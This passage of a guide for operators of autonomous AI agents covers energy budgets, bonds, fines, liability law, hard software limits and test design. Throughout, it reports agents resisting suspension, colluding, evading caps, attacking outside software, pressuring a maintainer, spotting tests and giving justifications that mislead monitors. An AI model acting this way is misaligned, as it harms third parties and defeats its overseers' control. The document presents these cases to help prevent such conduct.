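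Incentives tied to continuation seem to bring little benefit so far. Removing them changed the return on computation by only 0.1% in Su's simulation, where the other incentives were already strong enough. Su also ran 60 tasks with real language models and told some that their bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. With a fixed model and budget, the success rate was 86.7% with that message and 90.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of the tasks were too easy to reveal an improvement. Still, an operator has little reason to offer deferred pay, and one that does should cap it at a small sum, such as a day's earnings.

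### Before the balance reaches zero

Reversible suspension reduces what the agent stands to lose, but how well it works depends on which agents get restarted. An agent with 3 units choosing between the safe job and the fake invoice illustrates this.

| What happens at zero | Chance of continuing after the safe job | Chance of continuing after the fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The stop is final | 0% | 10% |
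| The operator restarts 90% of agents | 90% | 91% |
| The operator restarts 90% of honest agents and 50% of those that attempted fraud | 90% | 55% |

If the operator ignores how the agent behaved, the fake invoice still has a slight advantage. Before restarting the agent, the operator therefore needs to review what it did. The restart also shouldn't depend on donations from other agents. When Hansen and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own energy, agents almost never donated, so a stop that a donation could reverse was nearly always permanent. The operator can set a review date in advance and keep the agent's files and settings until then.

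A minimum income lets an agent cover its upkeep with the safe job. In the example, 1 extra unit would be enough for tonight. The accounting agent needs 9 units for a full day's upkeep and one attempt. But if the firm tops its balance up to 9 every morning, ending the day with 5 units leaves the agent no better off than ending with 3, so it gains nothing from a small honest profit. A fixed daily payment avoids this problem because the agent keeps whatever else it earns. OpenLife's $15 a day was such a payment.

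A fixed payment may keep a useless agent running indefinitely. The operator can limit the payment to two weeks and then decide whether the agent is worth its cost. In Su's simulation, changing the base pay had almost no effect on returns, but the formula for the simulated agent's effort did not include base pay, so the result is little evidence of how real agents would behave.

An early warning gives the operator time to choose between these measures. To be sure of two full days' notice, the firm should set the accounting agent's alert at 18 units, because the agent loses 9 units on a day when it attempts a batch and fails. An alert at 6 units, based on the average loss of 3 units a day, could come less than a day before the balance runs out. The software should use its own records and send the alert to a person. The agent needs to know how much it can spend on the current job, but not how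 close it is to being deactivated.

The operator should also arrange for someone else to take over the work. Zhang and colleagues found that a reliable substitute reduced how often agents blocked the outcome, from 24% of runs to about 16%. The accounting firm could have its software save the matched invoices after every batch and set aside 4 units that the agent can use only for handover notes. Another agent or a clerk can then continue from the last saved batch. Anything that exists only in the agent's memory, like the clinic's notes, should be copied out well before the balance runs low.

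The software should carry out the suspension itself instead of asking the agent to do it. When the required step happened automatically unless the agent intervened, agents blocked it in about 16% of runs, down from 24%, but they objected more often. Some agents cancelled the scheduled step, so agents shouldn't have tools that can change the schedule.

Finally, leaving survival out of the instructions takes no extra work, and Su's results give no sign that a threat improves performance. It isn't enough by itself, since GPT-4o attacked its neighbour without a survival goal, and removing the instruction to survive changed little in Zhang and Shang's worlds. The accounting firm could tell its agent: "Match these invoices within your spending limit. If you reach it, save your work and stop. A person will review the remaining batch."

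## Deter harm with penalties, bonds and hard limits

An agent with plenty of energy may still gain more from a harmful act than from honest work. An operator can make the act unprofitable or use software to make it impossible.

### When a penalty is large enough

In his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from a crime against the likely punishment. For an agent that calculates in the same way, a penalty deters an act when

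chance of detection × penalty > gain from the act

The left-hand side is the expected sanction. In the idle-fee example, a 30% chance of a 400-unit fine gave an expected sanction of 120 units, more than the 90 the agent gained from the harmful act. An idle fee raises the sanction needed to deter harm.

In theory, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection, but an agent can't pay more than it owns. A 400-unit fine with a 30% chance of detection has the same expected value as a 200-unit fine with a 60% chance. An operator may be tempted to set a huge fine and rarely check, because raising a fine is easier than keeping logs and having people review them.

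Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in his 1986 paper *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person is judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders. They have too little reason to be careful, because any loss beyond their own wealth falls on somebody else. An agent with a small balance is in the same position.

| What the agent stands to lose | Expected sanction | Average result of the harmful act |
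|---|---|---|
| The full fine of 400 | 120 | −30 |
| A balance of 50 | 15 | +75 |
| A balance of 50 and the 90 it gained | 42 | +48 |
| A bond of 300 | 90 | 0 |
| A bond of 350 | 105 | −15 |

Raising the fine from 400 to 4,000 would make no difference to the agent with 50 units. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would lose only 50 units, which is less than it gains from the act, unless the operator could also recover that gain. Taking the fine from the agent's working balance also leaves it with less to lose next time, and agents with balances near zero already have the most reason to gamble.

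A bond solves this by setting the penalty aside in advance. The agent deposits energy or money in a separate account and forfeits it if it causes harm. The smallest bond that works is

gain from the act / chance of detection = 90 / 0.3 = 300

With a bond of exactly 300, the agent breaks even, so the operator should ask for slightly more. The operator has to hold the bond in a separate account, or the agent could spend the money before anyone discovers the harm. The bond must also count towards whatever the agent is trying to increase. If the operator scores the agent only on its working balance, forfeiting the bond doesn't lower its score. The agent should keep its claim to the bond if it is suspended for lack of energy. Otherwise the bond, like deferred pay, gives it a reason to resist suspension.

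This calculation covers a single act. Suppose the agent can repeat the act five times before the next review, for a total gain of 450 units. The chance that the review catches at least one of these acts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so the expected loss from a 300-unit bond is about 250 units, well below the gain. The operator would need a bond of about 541 units to offset that gain, or could allow only one such act between reviews and keep the bond near 300.

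### What bonds cost, and how to reduce the cost

Bonds shut out poor newcomers. The accounting agent starts with 20 units and gains only 1.8 a day, even if it gets 90% of its batches right. At that rate, saving 300 units for the bond would take 167 days. An agent that had just stolen 300 units could post the bond at once, so the ability to afford one is no evidence of honesty.

Bonds also tie up resources. A 300-unit bond would pay for the computation in 75 of the accounting agent's batches. If the bonds are in dollars, an operator with 100 agents has $30,000 sitting idle.

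The third cost falls on honest agents that make mistakes or trigger a false alarm. If an honest agent forfeits its bond on 2% of jobs, the harmful act raises the chance of forfeiture by only 28 percentage points, from 2% to 30%. The smallest effective bond is then

90 / (0.30 − 0.02) = 321

An honest agent loses an average of about 6 units per job to wrongful forfeiture. If it nets only 2 units per job before that loss, as the accounting agent does when it gets half its batches right, it would do better to refuse the work.

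An appeal can fix much of this. If a reviewer overturns three out of four wrongful forfeitures and no correct ones, the chance of losing the bond by mistake falls to 0.5%. The bond can then be cut to about 305 units. This lowers the average loss per job to 1.5 units and leaves the accounting agent a small profit.

The reviewer should have had no part in the original decision. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes this kind of separation for an economy in which agents deposit digital tokens and lose them for misconduct. One branch writes the rules, another does the work and a third judges it. Ruan works for the foundation behind the tokens and so has an interest in the scheme, but the division makes sense without a blockchain. An operator should also pass forfeited money to the victims, because keeping it would let the operator profit from finding violations.

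Graduated bonds help newcomers. If the software lets a new accounting agent misdirect at most 3 units, a bond of 10 is enough, which leaves the agent 10 units for a day's upkeep and one attempt. The operator can add part of the agent's earnings to the bond, and once the bond reaches 100, the software can raise the limit to 30 units. The limit should depend on the bond and not just on the agent's record, because an agent could behave well on small jobs and cheat on its first large one.

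Penalties can be graduated too. A first minor violation might cost the agent a tenth of its bond, so that it still has something to lose. After a serious violation, the software should remove the agent's riskier permissions until the bond is full again.

### Fine the agent or make the operator pay

A fine works only if the agent responds to it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen acknowledge that money can motivate human workers but that an AI agent's response is less clear and depends on its training. A fine in points also doesn't compensate the victim. If someone pays an agent's false invoice, deducting 400 points from the agent doesn't return the money.

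Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A liable operator can do things an agent can't, such as change the goal, remove a tool, switch to another model or add a check. Suppose an agent makes five errors a year that cost customers $600 each, and an approval step costing $1,000 a year would prevent four of them. An operator that has to compensate customers would cut its annual costs from $3,000 to $1,600 by adding the step. If the operator only had to deduct points from the agent, the step would cost it $1,000 and save it nothing.

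Strict liability gives an operator more reason to use an agent less in work that causes damage even when everyone takes care, because the operator pays for the harm however careful it was. If it were liable only for recklessness, it could avoid paying by taking the obvious precautions.

The judgment-proof problem arises again when the operator is small. A company with $50,000 can't compensate victims for a $5 million loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that loss. One remedy is compulsory insurance, because an insurer can charge more for a dangerous design or refuse to cover it. Another is joint and several liability, which lets victims recover their full loss from any responsible party and leaves the parties to divide the cost. The think tank LawAI recommends joint and several liability for harms involving AI. It also recommends that the law attribute the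 acts of an unsupervised model to a responsible person or company.

Liability can also discourage people from looking for problems. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks, and that society also needs rules that apply before harm occurs. Operators have a similar reason to avoid keeping detailed logs of their agents' behavior, since the logs could help someone sue them. A duty to keep records and report incidents would counter that.

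### Where the law puts the liability

US law is not yet clear about who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it should pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that nobody might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

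Existing law may still cover many cases. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm testified that victims and regulators could rely on state tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, and on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

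Bills in Congress divide the responsibility differently:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill on hacking by AI agents. When Hawley announced it, Roll Call reported that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, adds that both operators and developers could face criminal as well as civil liability.
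- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It would make it easier for third parties to sue them, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains.
- The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers, the businesses that put a system into use.
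- The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties and would let states pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

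Who is liable for harm affects which causes get fixed. A developer can train a model to refuse fraud, but the operator in the seven-model business trial told agents to make as much money as they could and gave them a tool for invoicing strangers. If only developers had to pay, an operator that didn't build its own model would have less reason to change such instructions. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would let victims seek damages from developers, distributors and deployers, with each paying according to its contribution to the harm. It would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto other businesses. Another of the group's model bills would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not need to prove negligence or a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

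Europe also has a gap in its liability law, since the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents involving agents. Until the law is clearer, an operator would be unwise to assume that the model's developer will pay damages.

### Charge for the harm itself

Some activities cause a little harm but are still worth doing. For these, an operator can charge the agent for the harm its action does to others. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. An agent that gains 90 units from an action and is charged 60 for the harm will go ahead, leaving a net benefit of 30. If the harm is 200, it will not take the action.

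The agent that emailed 1,000 people cost them $100 in lost time, so the operator could charge it 10 cents per message. If the emails led to one $49 sale, the agent would lose $51, so it wouldn't send them. If its customers had asked to hear about new products and three of them bought one, it would take in $147 and the emails would be worth sending.

The charge works here because the software counts every email and the harm per message is fairly predictable. An operator that detects only some of the harm has to divide the charge by the chance of detection. An act that does 60 units of harm and has a 30% chance of detection would need a charge of 200 each time the operator finds it.

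How well a charge works depends on how accurately the operator estimates the harm. If the operator estimates the harm at 60 units and charges that amount, but the actual harm is 200, an agent that gains 90 will still go ahead, causing a net loss of 110 units. Some harms can't be reasonably estimated. When an agent altered 25 patients' medical records to fill a clinical trial, the changes could have led to a wrong treatment years later.

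Charging is also the wrong approach to acts that must never happen, because an agent will pay if it expects to gain more than the charge. It may also miscalculate. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right will still get about one wrong every day, which is too many if a mistake could delete a hospital's only backup.

### A ban in the prompt against an enforced fine

Many operators simply write "never do this" in the agent's instructions. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared such a ban with fines that the software enforced.

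In one experiment, two language-model agents ran competing firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make. Prices fell as total output rose, so the firms could earn more by dividing the market, with each making only one product. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes from one round to the next.

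The experiment had three versions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a fixed ban on colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a program that used no language model checked for suspicious patterns, such as each firm specialising in one product. It could then warn a firm, fine it or suspend it from the market.

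The fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. Apart from the minimum, a firm could always afford the fine because it was a share of what the firm had just earned. A firm fined 35% every round would gain from dividing the market only if that raised its profit by more than 54%. With a 75% fine, its profit would have to more than quadruple.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how much the firms specialised in each run and how much one firm dominated each product. They graded the run by comparing these measures with what economic theory predicts for competing firms.

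| Version | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | $79,829 |
| Ban in the prompt | 44.4% | 68.9% | $76,711 |
| Enforced sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall. It helped with Grok-4 Fast, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforced sanctions reduced the average level of collusion in all six combinations of models. If sanctions had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 2 in 64, or about 3%.

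The program intervened often, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so many agents changed course only after paying. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a firm whose market looked competitive again for two rounds earned a credit it could use to lower its fines.

Two features of the design probably make the result look stronger than it is. The patterns that triggered fines were largely the same ones that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to grade collusion, so agents could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder. The 16% fall in profits would suggest more competition, but the fines may account for part of it. The agents facing sanctions also received an updated notice of their status every round, while the others had only a fixed text or nothing. The notices may have reduced collusion even without the fines. A fourth version with notices but no fines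 would have separated the two effects.

Written rules and warnings also had uneven effects in Emergence World, *BAITBENCH* and *CoffeeBench*. A rule in the prompt is easy enough to add that it's worth including, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to prevent serious harm.

### Put the most important limits in the software

A fine still leaves the choice to the agent. For actions that must never happen, the operator needs a hard limit, where the software blocks the action whatever the agent decides.

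| Harm to prevent | Rule in the prompt | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to a fraudster | Pay only approved suppliers | The bank rejects payments to any account that a clerk hasn't approved |
| Falsified medical records | Never change a patient's history | The agent's login can read records but not edit them |
| Loss of the only backup | Don't delete backups | The backup is in an account that the agent can't reach |

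A hard limit has to cover every route to the harm, unlike the email cap that Qwen got around in the business trial. It's usually better to put the limit where all routes pass through, for example on the bank account instead of the payment tool. The agent also shouldn't have a password or tool that lets it change the limit.

Limits sometimes block honest work. Suppose the accounting firm's agent prepares 200 payments a day, two of them to new suppliers. If a clerk takes five minutes to check each new account, the limit adds ten minutes of work a day, which is a small burden for stopping a fraudulent transfer. Checking all 200 payments this way would take nearly 17 hours. The firm could let small payments to known suppliers through automatically and rely on a bond for those.

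A hard limit also improves detection because the software can record every attempt to cross it. One blocked payment may be a typing error, so the firm can start with a warning. If the agent then tries the same payment through another tool or splits it into smaller amounts, the software should suspend the agent's access to payments until a person has read the log.

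## Test the design before relying on it

Hard limits stop only the harms the operator has foreseen. To find out what else the incentives lead to, the operator can run the agents where their mistakes can't hurt anyone. The operator can then compare the results with those from a plain spending cap with no upkeep, bonuses or fines. If the cap does as well, the more complicated design isn't worth the trouble.

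The tests below are listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The pass marks are suggestions, and operators with more to lose should choose stricter ones. Operators should set the marks before the first run, because it's easy to find reasons to accept a bad result afterwards.

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Give the agent the same jobs with different budgets | It buys expensive help for at least 80% of the jobs that need it, when it can afford to, and for at most 10% of the others |
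| Compare the design with a plain spending cap | It yields more verified work per unit of energy, with no more harm per finished job |
| Change one condition at a time | No version leads to serious harm |
| Repeat the whole simulation | 60 runs pass without serious harm |
| Let the agent do real work while a person approves every message, payment and deletion | The reviewer has to block nothing serious for a month |

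### Does the agent respond to prices?

The charges and rewards in an energy budget all depend on the agent taking prices into account. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this with 304 tasks, mostly questions adapted from existing test sets. Each task has a budget and a price list. A keyword search of local files costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a "deep research" tool 260 and asking a person 520.

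Some tasks need only an ordinary search, so deep research is wasteful, while others require deep research. In the rest, the agent must choose between a cheap model and an expensive one, or stop because the question has a false premise.

In the next table, an agent succeeds at a task if it looks at the evidence and answers correctly within the budget. The 222 "spending" tasks come from groups where the expensive option is often right, and the 82 "saving" tasks come from groups where it is a waste.

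| Agent | All tasks | Spending tasks | Saving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 54% | 96% |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 56.9% | 45% | 90% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 50% | 74% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9% | 46% | 74% |
| Sonnet | 24.0% | 30% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.9% | 4% | 5% |

Only the bottom three agents bought their tools from the price list above. The top four worked in a folder of files, and the researchers estimated their effort afterwards from running time and file changes. The top four's scores therefore can't show whether those agents considered prices.

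The three models that did face the prices handled them badly. Sonnet went over budget on 74% of the tasks that a cheap search could solve, and Gemini on 99%. GPT-5.4 spent only 97 units per task, but it succeeded so rarely that it spent about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

Wu and colleagues then varied the budget. On the 115 tasks that required deep research, the full route to the answer used about 322 units. GPT-5.4 used deep research on none of these tasks with a budget of 202 units, on one with 370 and on three with 644. On 72 tasks where a search that used fewer units was enough, all three agents spent more as the budget grew, and Gemini's use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4%. An agent can therefore stay within its budget without using it to make decisions.

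A high average score can hide the same weakness. A script that always bought deep research, and could then read the correct answer, scored 76.3% overall but only 12.2% on the saving tasks. Wu and colleagues therefore also report the lower of an agent's two group scores.

Each agent tried each task only once, and newer models may do better. But an operator can easily copy the method with 20 jobs that need an expensive tool and 20 that don't, using one budget below the tool's price and one well above it. It can also test a fine by raising it and checking whether the agent changes its behavior. If the agent fails these tests, the software should make the choice instead. The accounting firm's software could send an invoice to an expensive image reader only when the cheap one can't read the total.

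### Measure work and harm together

Five measures cover most of what an operator needs to know:

- Share of periods active: the periods an agent spends above zero, divided by all periods.
- Agents that ran out: the share that reached zero at least once. An agent that a donor revives the next day counts here, even if it is active almost all the time.
- Verified output per unit of energy: jobs that pass the check, divided by all the energy used, including on failed jobs.
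- Harmful acts per unit of output: confirmed harmful acts for every 100 verified jobs.
- Justified refusals: the share of refusals that a reviewer upholds.

In this invented example, an operator tests three designs on the same jobs. Each has ten runs of 30 days with five agents.

| Measure | Plain spending cap | Upkeep and a bond | Idle fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days active | 90% | 88% | 97% |
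| Jobs attempted | 900 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Verified jobs | 450 | 500 | 600 |
| Energy used | 7,500 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Verified jobs per 100 units of energy | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Harmful acts | 9 | 5 | 30 |
| Harmful acts per 100 verified jobs | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Justified refusals | 64 of 80 | 72 of 90 | 12 of 20 |
| Agents that ran out | 8 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The idle fee produces the busiest agents, the most finished work and the fewest shutdowns, but also the most harm relative to output. Compared with upkeep and a bond, it adds 100 verified jobs and 25 harmful acts, one for every four extra jobs. The operator would be better off with the bond, although its advantage over the plain cap is small and needs more runs to confirm.

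A forged medical record and a rude email shouldn't count equally in these ratios, so the operator should list serious harm separately. The share of justified refusals also leaves out bad jobs the agent accepted. The operator can check for those by planting a few jobs the agent ought to refuse.

Averaging ratios across runs can also mislead, because it gives a short run as much weight as a long one. Hansen and colleagues did this with the energy earned per unit spent in each run. If an agent spends 50 units and earns 100 in one run, then spends 450 and earns 225 in another, the ratios are 2.0 and 0.5. Their average of 1.25 suggests a profit, but the agent spent 500 units in total and earned only 325. Operators should also divide total energy earned by total energy spent, which here gives 0.65.

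### Change one thing at a time

The operator can then look for the causes of these figures by changing one condition and keeping the jobs, starting balances and random seeds the same.

| Change | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Make energy meaningless, so that agents at zero carry on | Whether the risk of running out drives the behavior |
| Remove any mention of survival | Whether the instructions drive it |
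| Cut the supply of jobs | Whether agents turn to harm when honest work is short |
| Add a tempting harmful action | Whether agents refrain from harm that would pay |
| Mix models | Whether one model's conduct spreads to others |

When energy became symbolic in Zhang and Shang's worlds, gifts almost vanished but agents kept competing for tasks. If fraud also continues when energy is symbolic, a minimum income is unlikely to stop it. Agents that can't run out of energy also have more days to misbehave, so the operator should compare harmful acts per active day.

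Words other than "survive" are also worth varying. Zhang and Shang replaced the political terms in their instructions with neutral symbols without changing the agents' powers. The agents still competed for office, with about 0.3 more candidacies a day. But calling a scenario a game seemed to make GPT-4o less aggressive.

To create a real shortage, the operator should offer fewer jobs than there are agents, which *The Energy Society* didn't do.

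The tempting action has to be easy as well as useful, as an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, giving several models access to the open internet. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it.

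Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated challenges for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In each, a model had already failed several times and could try a forbidden attack on an outsider's software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of the attack, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack an easier target, so an operator should read why an agent declined as well as count how often it did.

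Testing different models together can reveal problems that no model shows alone, as Emergence World suggested. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also recommends adding a malfunctioning agent to a simulation. The accounting firm could add an agent that sends false invoices to the others, then count how many pay them.

### How much a clean result proves

If an agent does harm in a fraction p of its decisions, and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so any higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful decision. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication.

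If an agent commits no harmful act in 150 independent decisions, its true rate of harmful acts could still be as high as 2% (3/150). At that rate, an agent that makes 200 decisions a day would cause harm four times daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 decisions without a harmful act.

Decisions within one run aren't independent, however. An agent in *The Energy Society* that stayed active throughout made 150 choices over five runs, but it remembered its last ten days and reacted to the same rivals. One early theft could affect every later decision in that run. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting such observations as independent, and advises reducing each independent run to one number before comparing runs. Zhang and Shang took the recommended approach when they treated 18,349 model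 calls as 12 worlds.

The malicious actions in the AISI incident were clustered. CyberScoop counted 19 of them in 10 of the 122 runs, but if they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. Part of the clustering came from differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected, which leaves one affected run among the other 79. An operator therefore needs to test the model it plans to use and keep the results separate from those of other models.

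If each whole run counts as one observation, five runs without harm are weak evidence that a design is safe. The rule of three is too rough for so few runs, but the exact 95% upper limit for n harmless runs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), still allows harm in up to 45% of runs. The limit falls to about 10% after 30 harmless runs, 5% after 60 and 1% after 300. Few published simulations are repeated that often, although *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a 30-day simulation of an online forum 30 times with different seeds.

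An operator can learn more from each test run by simulating the conditions that make harm attractive. Suppose it simulates 300 separate days on which the agent has no honest work to do, and finds no harm. The rate of harm on such days is then probably below 1%. If they make up one day in 20 of real use, they should lead to harm on fewer than 0.05% of all days.

That estimate holds only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives limits of this kind for multi-step tasks, warns that audits don't test the assumptions behind them.

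### When the agent recognises the test

An agent may behave well only because it has noticed that it is in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would correctly identify the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. But the models were asked directly, so the results don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

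Järviniemi and colleagues found that harmful attempts in their simulated challenges fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 1% or less with the Anthropic models that followed it. But Mythos 5 suspected a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, and the newer models suspected one far more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at spotting the test.

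On the other side, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research from the same year in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. In its own checks, Anthropic linked a choice by the model to awareness of a test in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior.

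The opposite mistake, treating a real system as a simulation, is just as dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. An operator should therefore count a harmful act in a test as harm even if the agent reasoned that the victims were simulated, as Järviniemi and colleagues also recommend.

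An operator also can't settle the matter by asking the agent what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, then restarted the model from just before its attack. With all 16 added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run when it resumed the task. Even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

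Tests that copy real jobs, including their tools and message formats, give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested. The operator can also count separately the runs in which the agent never mentions a test. If 60 runs show no harm but the agent mentions a test in 40 of them, only 20 remain, and 20 runs without harm are still consistent with a harm rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. This is one reason to finish with a month of real work under a reviewer's control.

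### What to watch for in live use

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent uses more energy but verifies no more jobs | Limit resubmissions and tighten the stopping rule |
| More agents run out, although their success rates haven't changed | Check prices and the supply of jobs |
| Refusals fall when work is scarce | Suspend any idle fee |
| Complaints, refunds or reopened jobs increase | Hold payments for longer and review more of the work |
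| The provider changes the model, or the operator adds a tool | Repeat the tests before restoring full access |
| The agent puts pressure on somebody who has turned it down | Stop the agent |
| Data or money leaves the system without explanation | Stop the agent |
| The agent alters its own logs, limits or balance | Stop the agent |

Two of the reasons for stopping come from real cases. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib after he rejected its code. At AISI, unusual data transfers revealed what the agents were doing, and staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

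For less serious harm, the operator can use its test results to set an alarm threshold. The design with upkeep and a bond averaged one harmful act per 100 verified jobs. If harmful acts were independent, four or more in 100 jobs would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so four is a sensible point to pause and review the incentives. Because harm tends to cluster, false alarms will be somewhat more common than 2%.

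Monitoring should focus on what agents do, since their stated reasons can mislead a reviewer. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5's faulty justifications would probably have got its behavior past the company's monitor, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Reading every log closely would take a lot of resources, but a simple search can narrow them down. When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the search flagged. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents.

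After stopping the agent, the operator can replay its work from just before the harm, using simulated tools and changing one incentive at a time. The operator should restore the agent's access only when repeated runs of that scenario and of the original tests show no harmful behavior.
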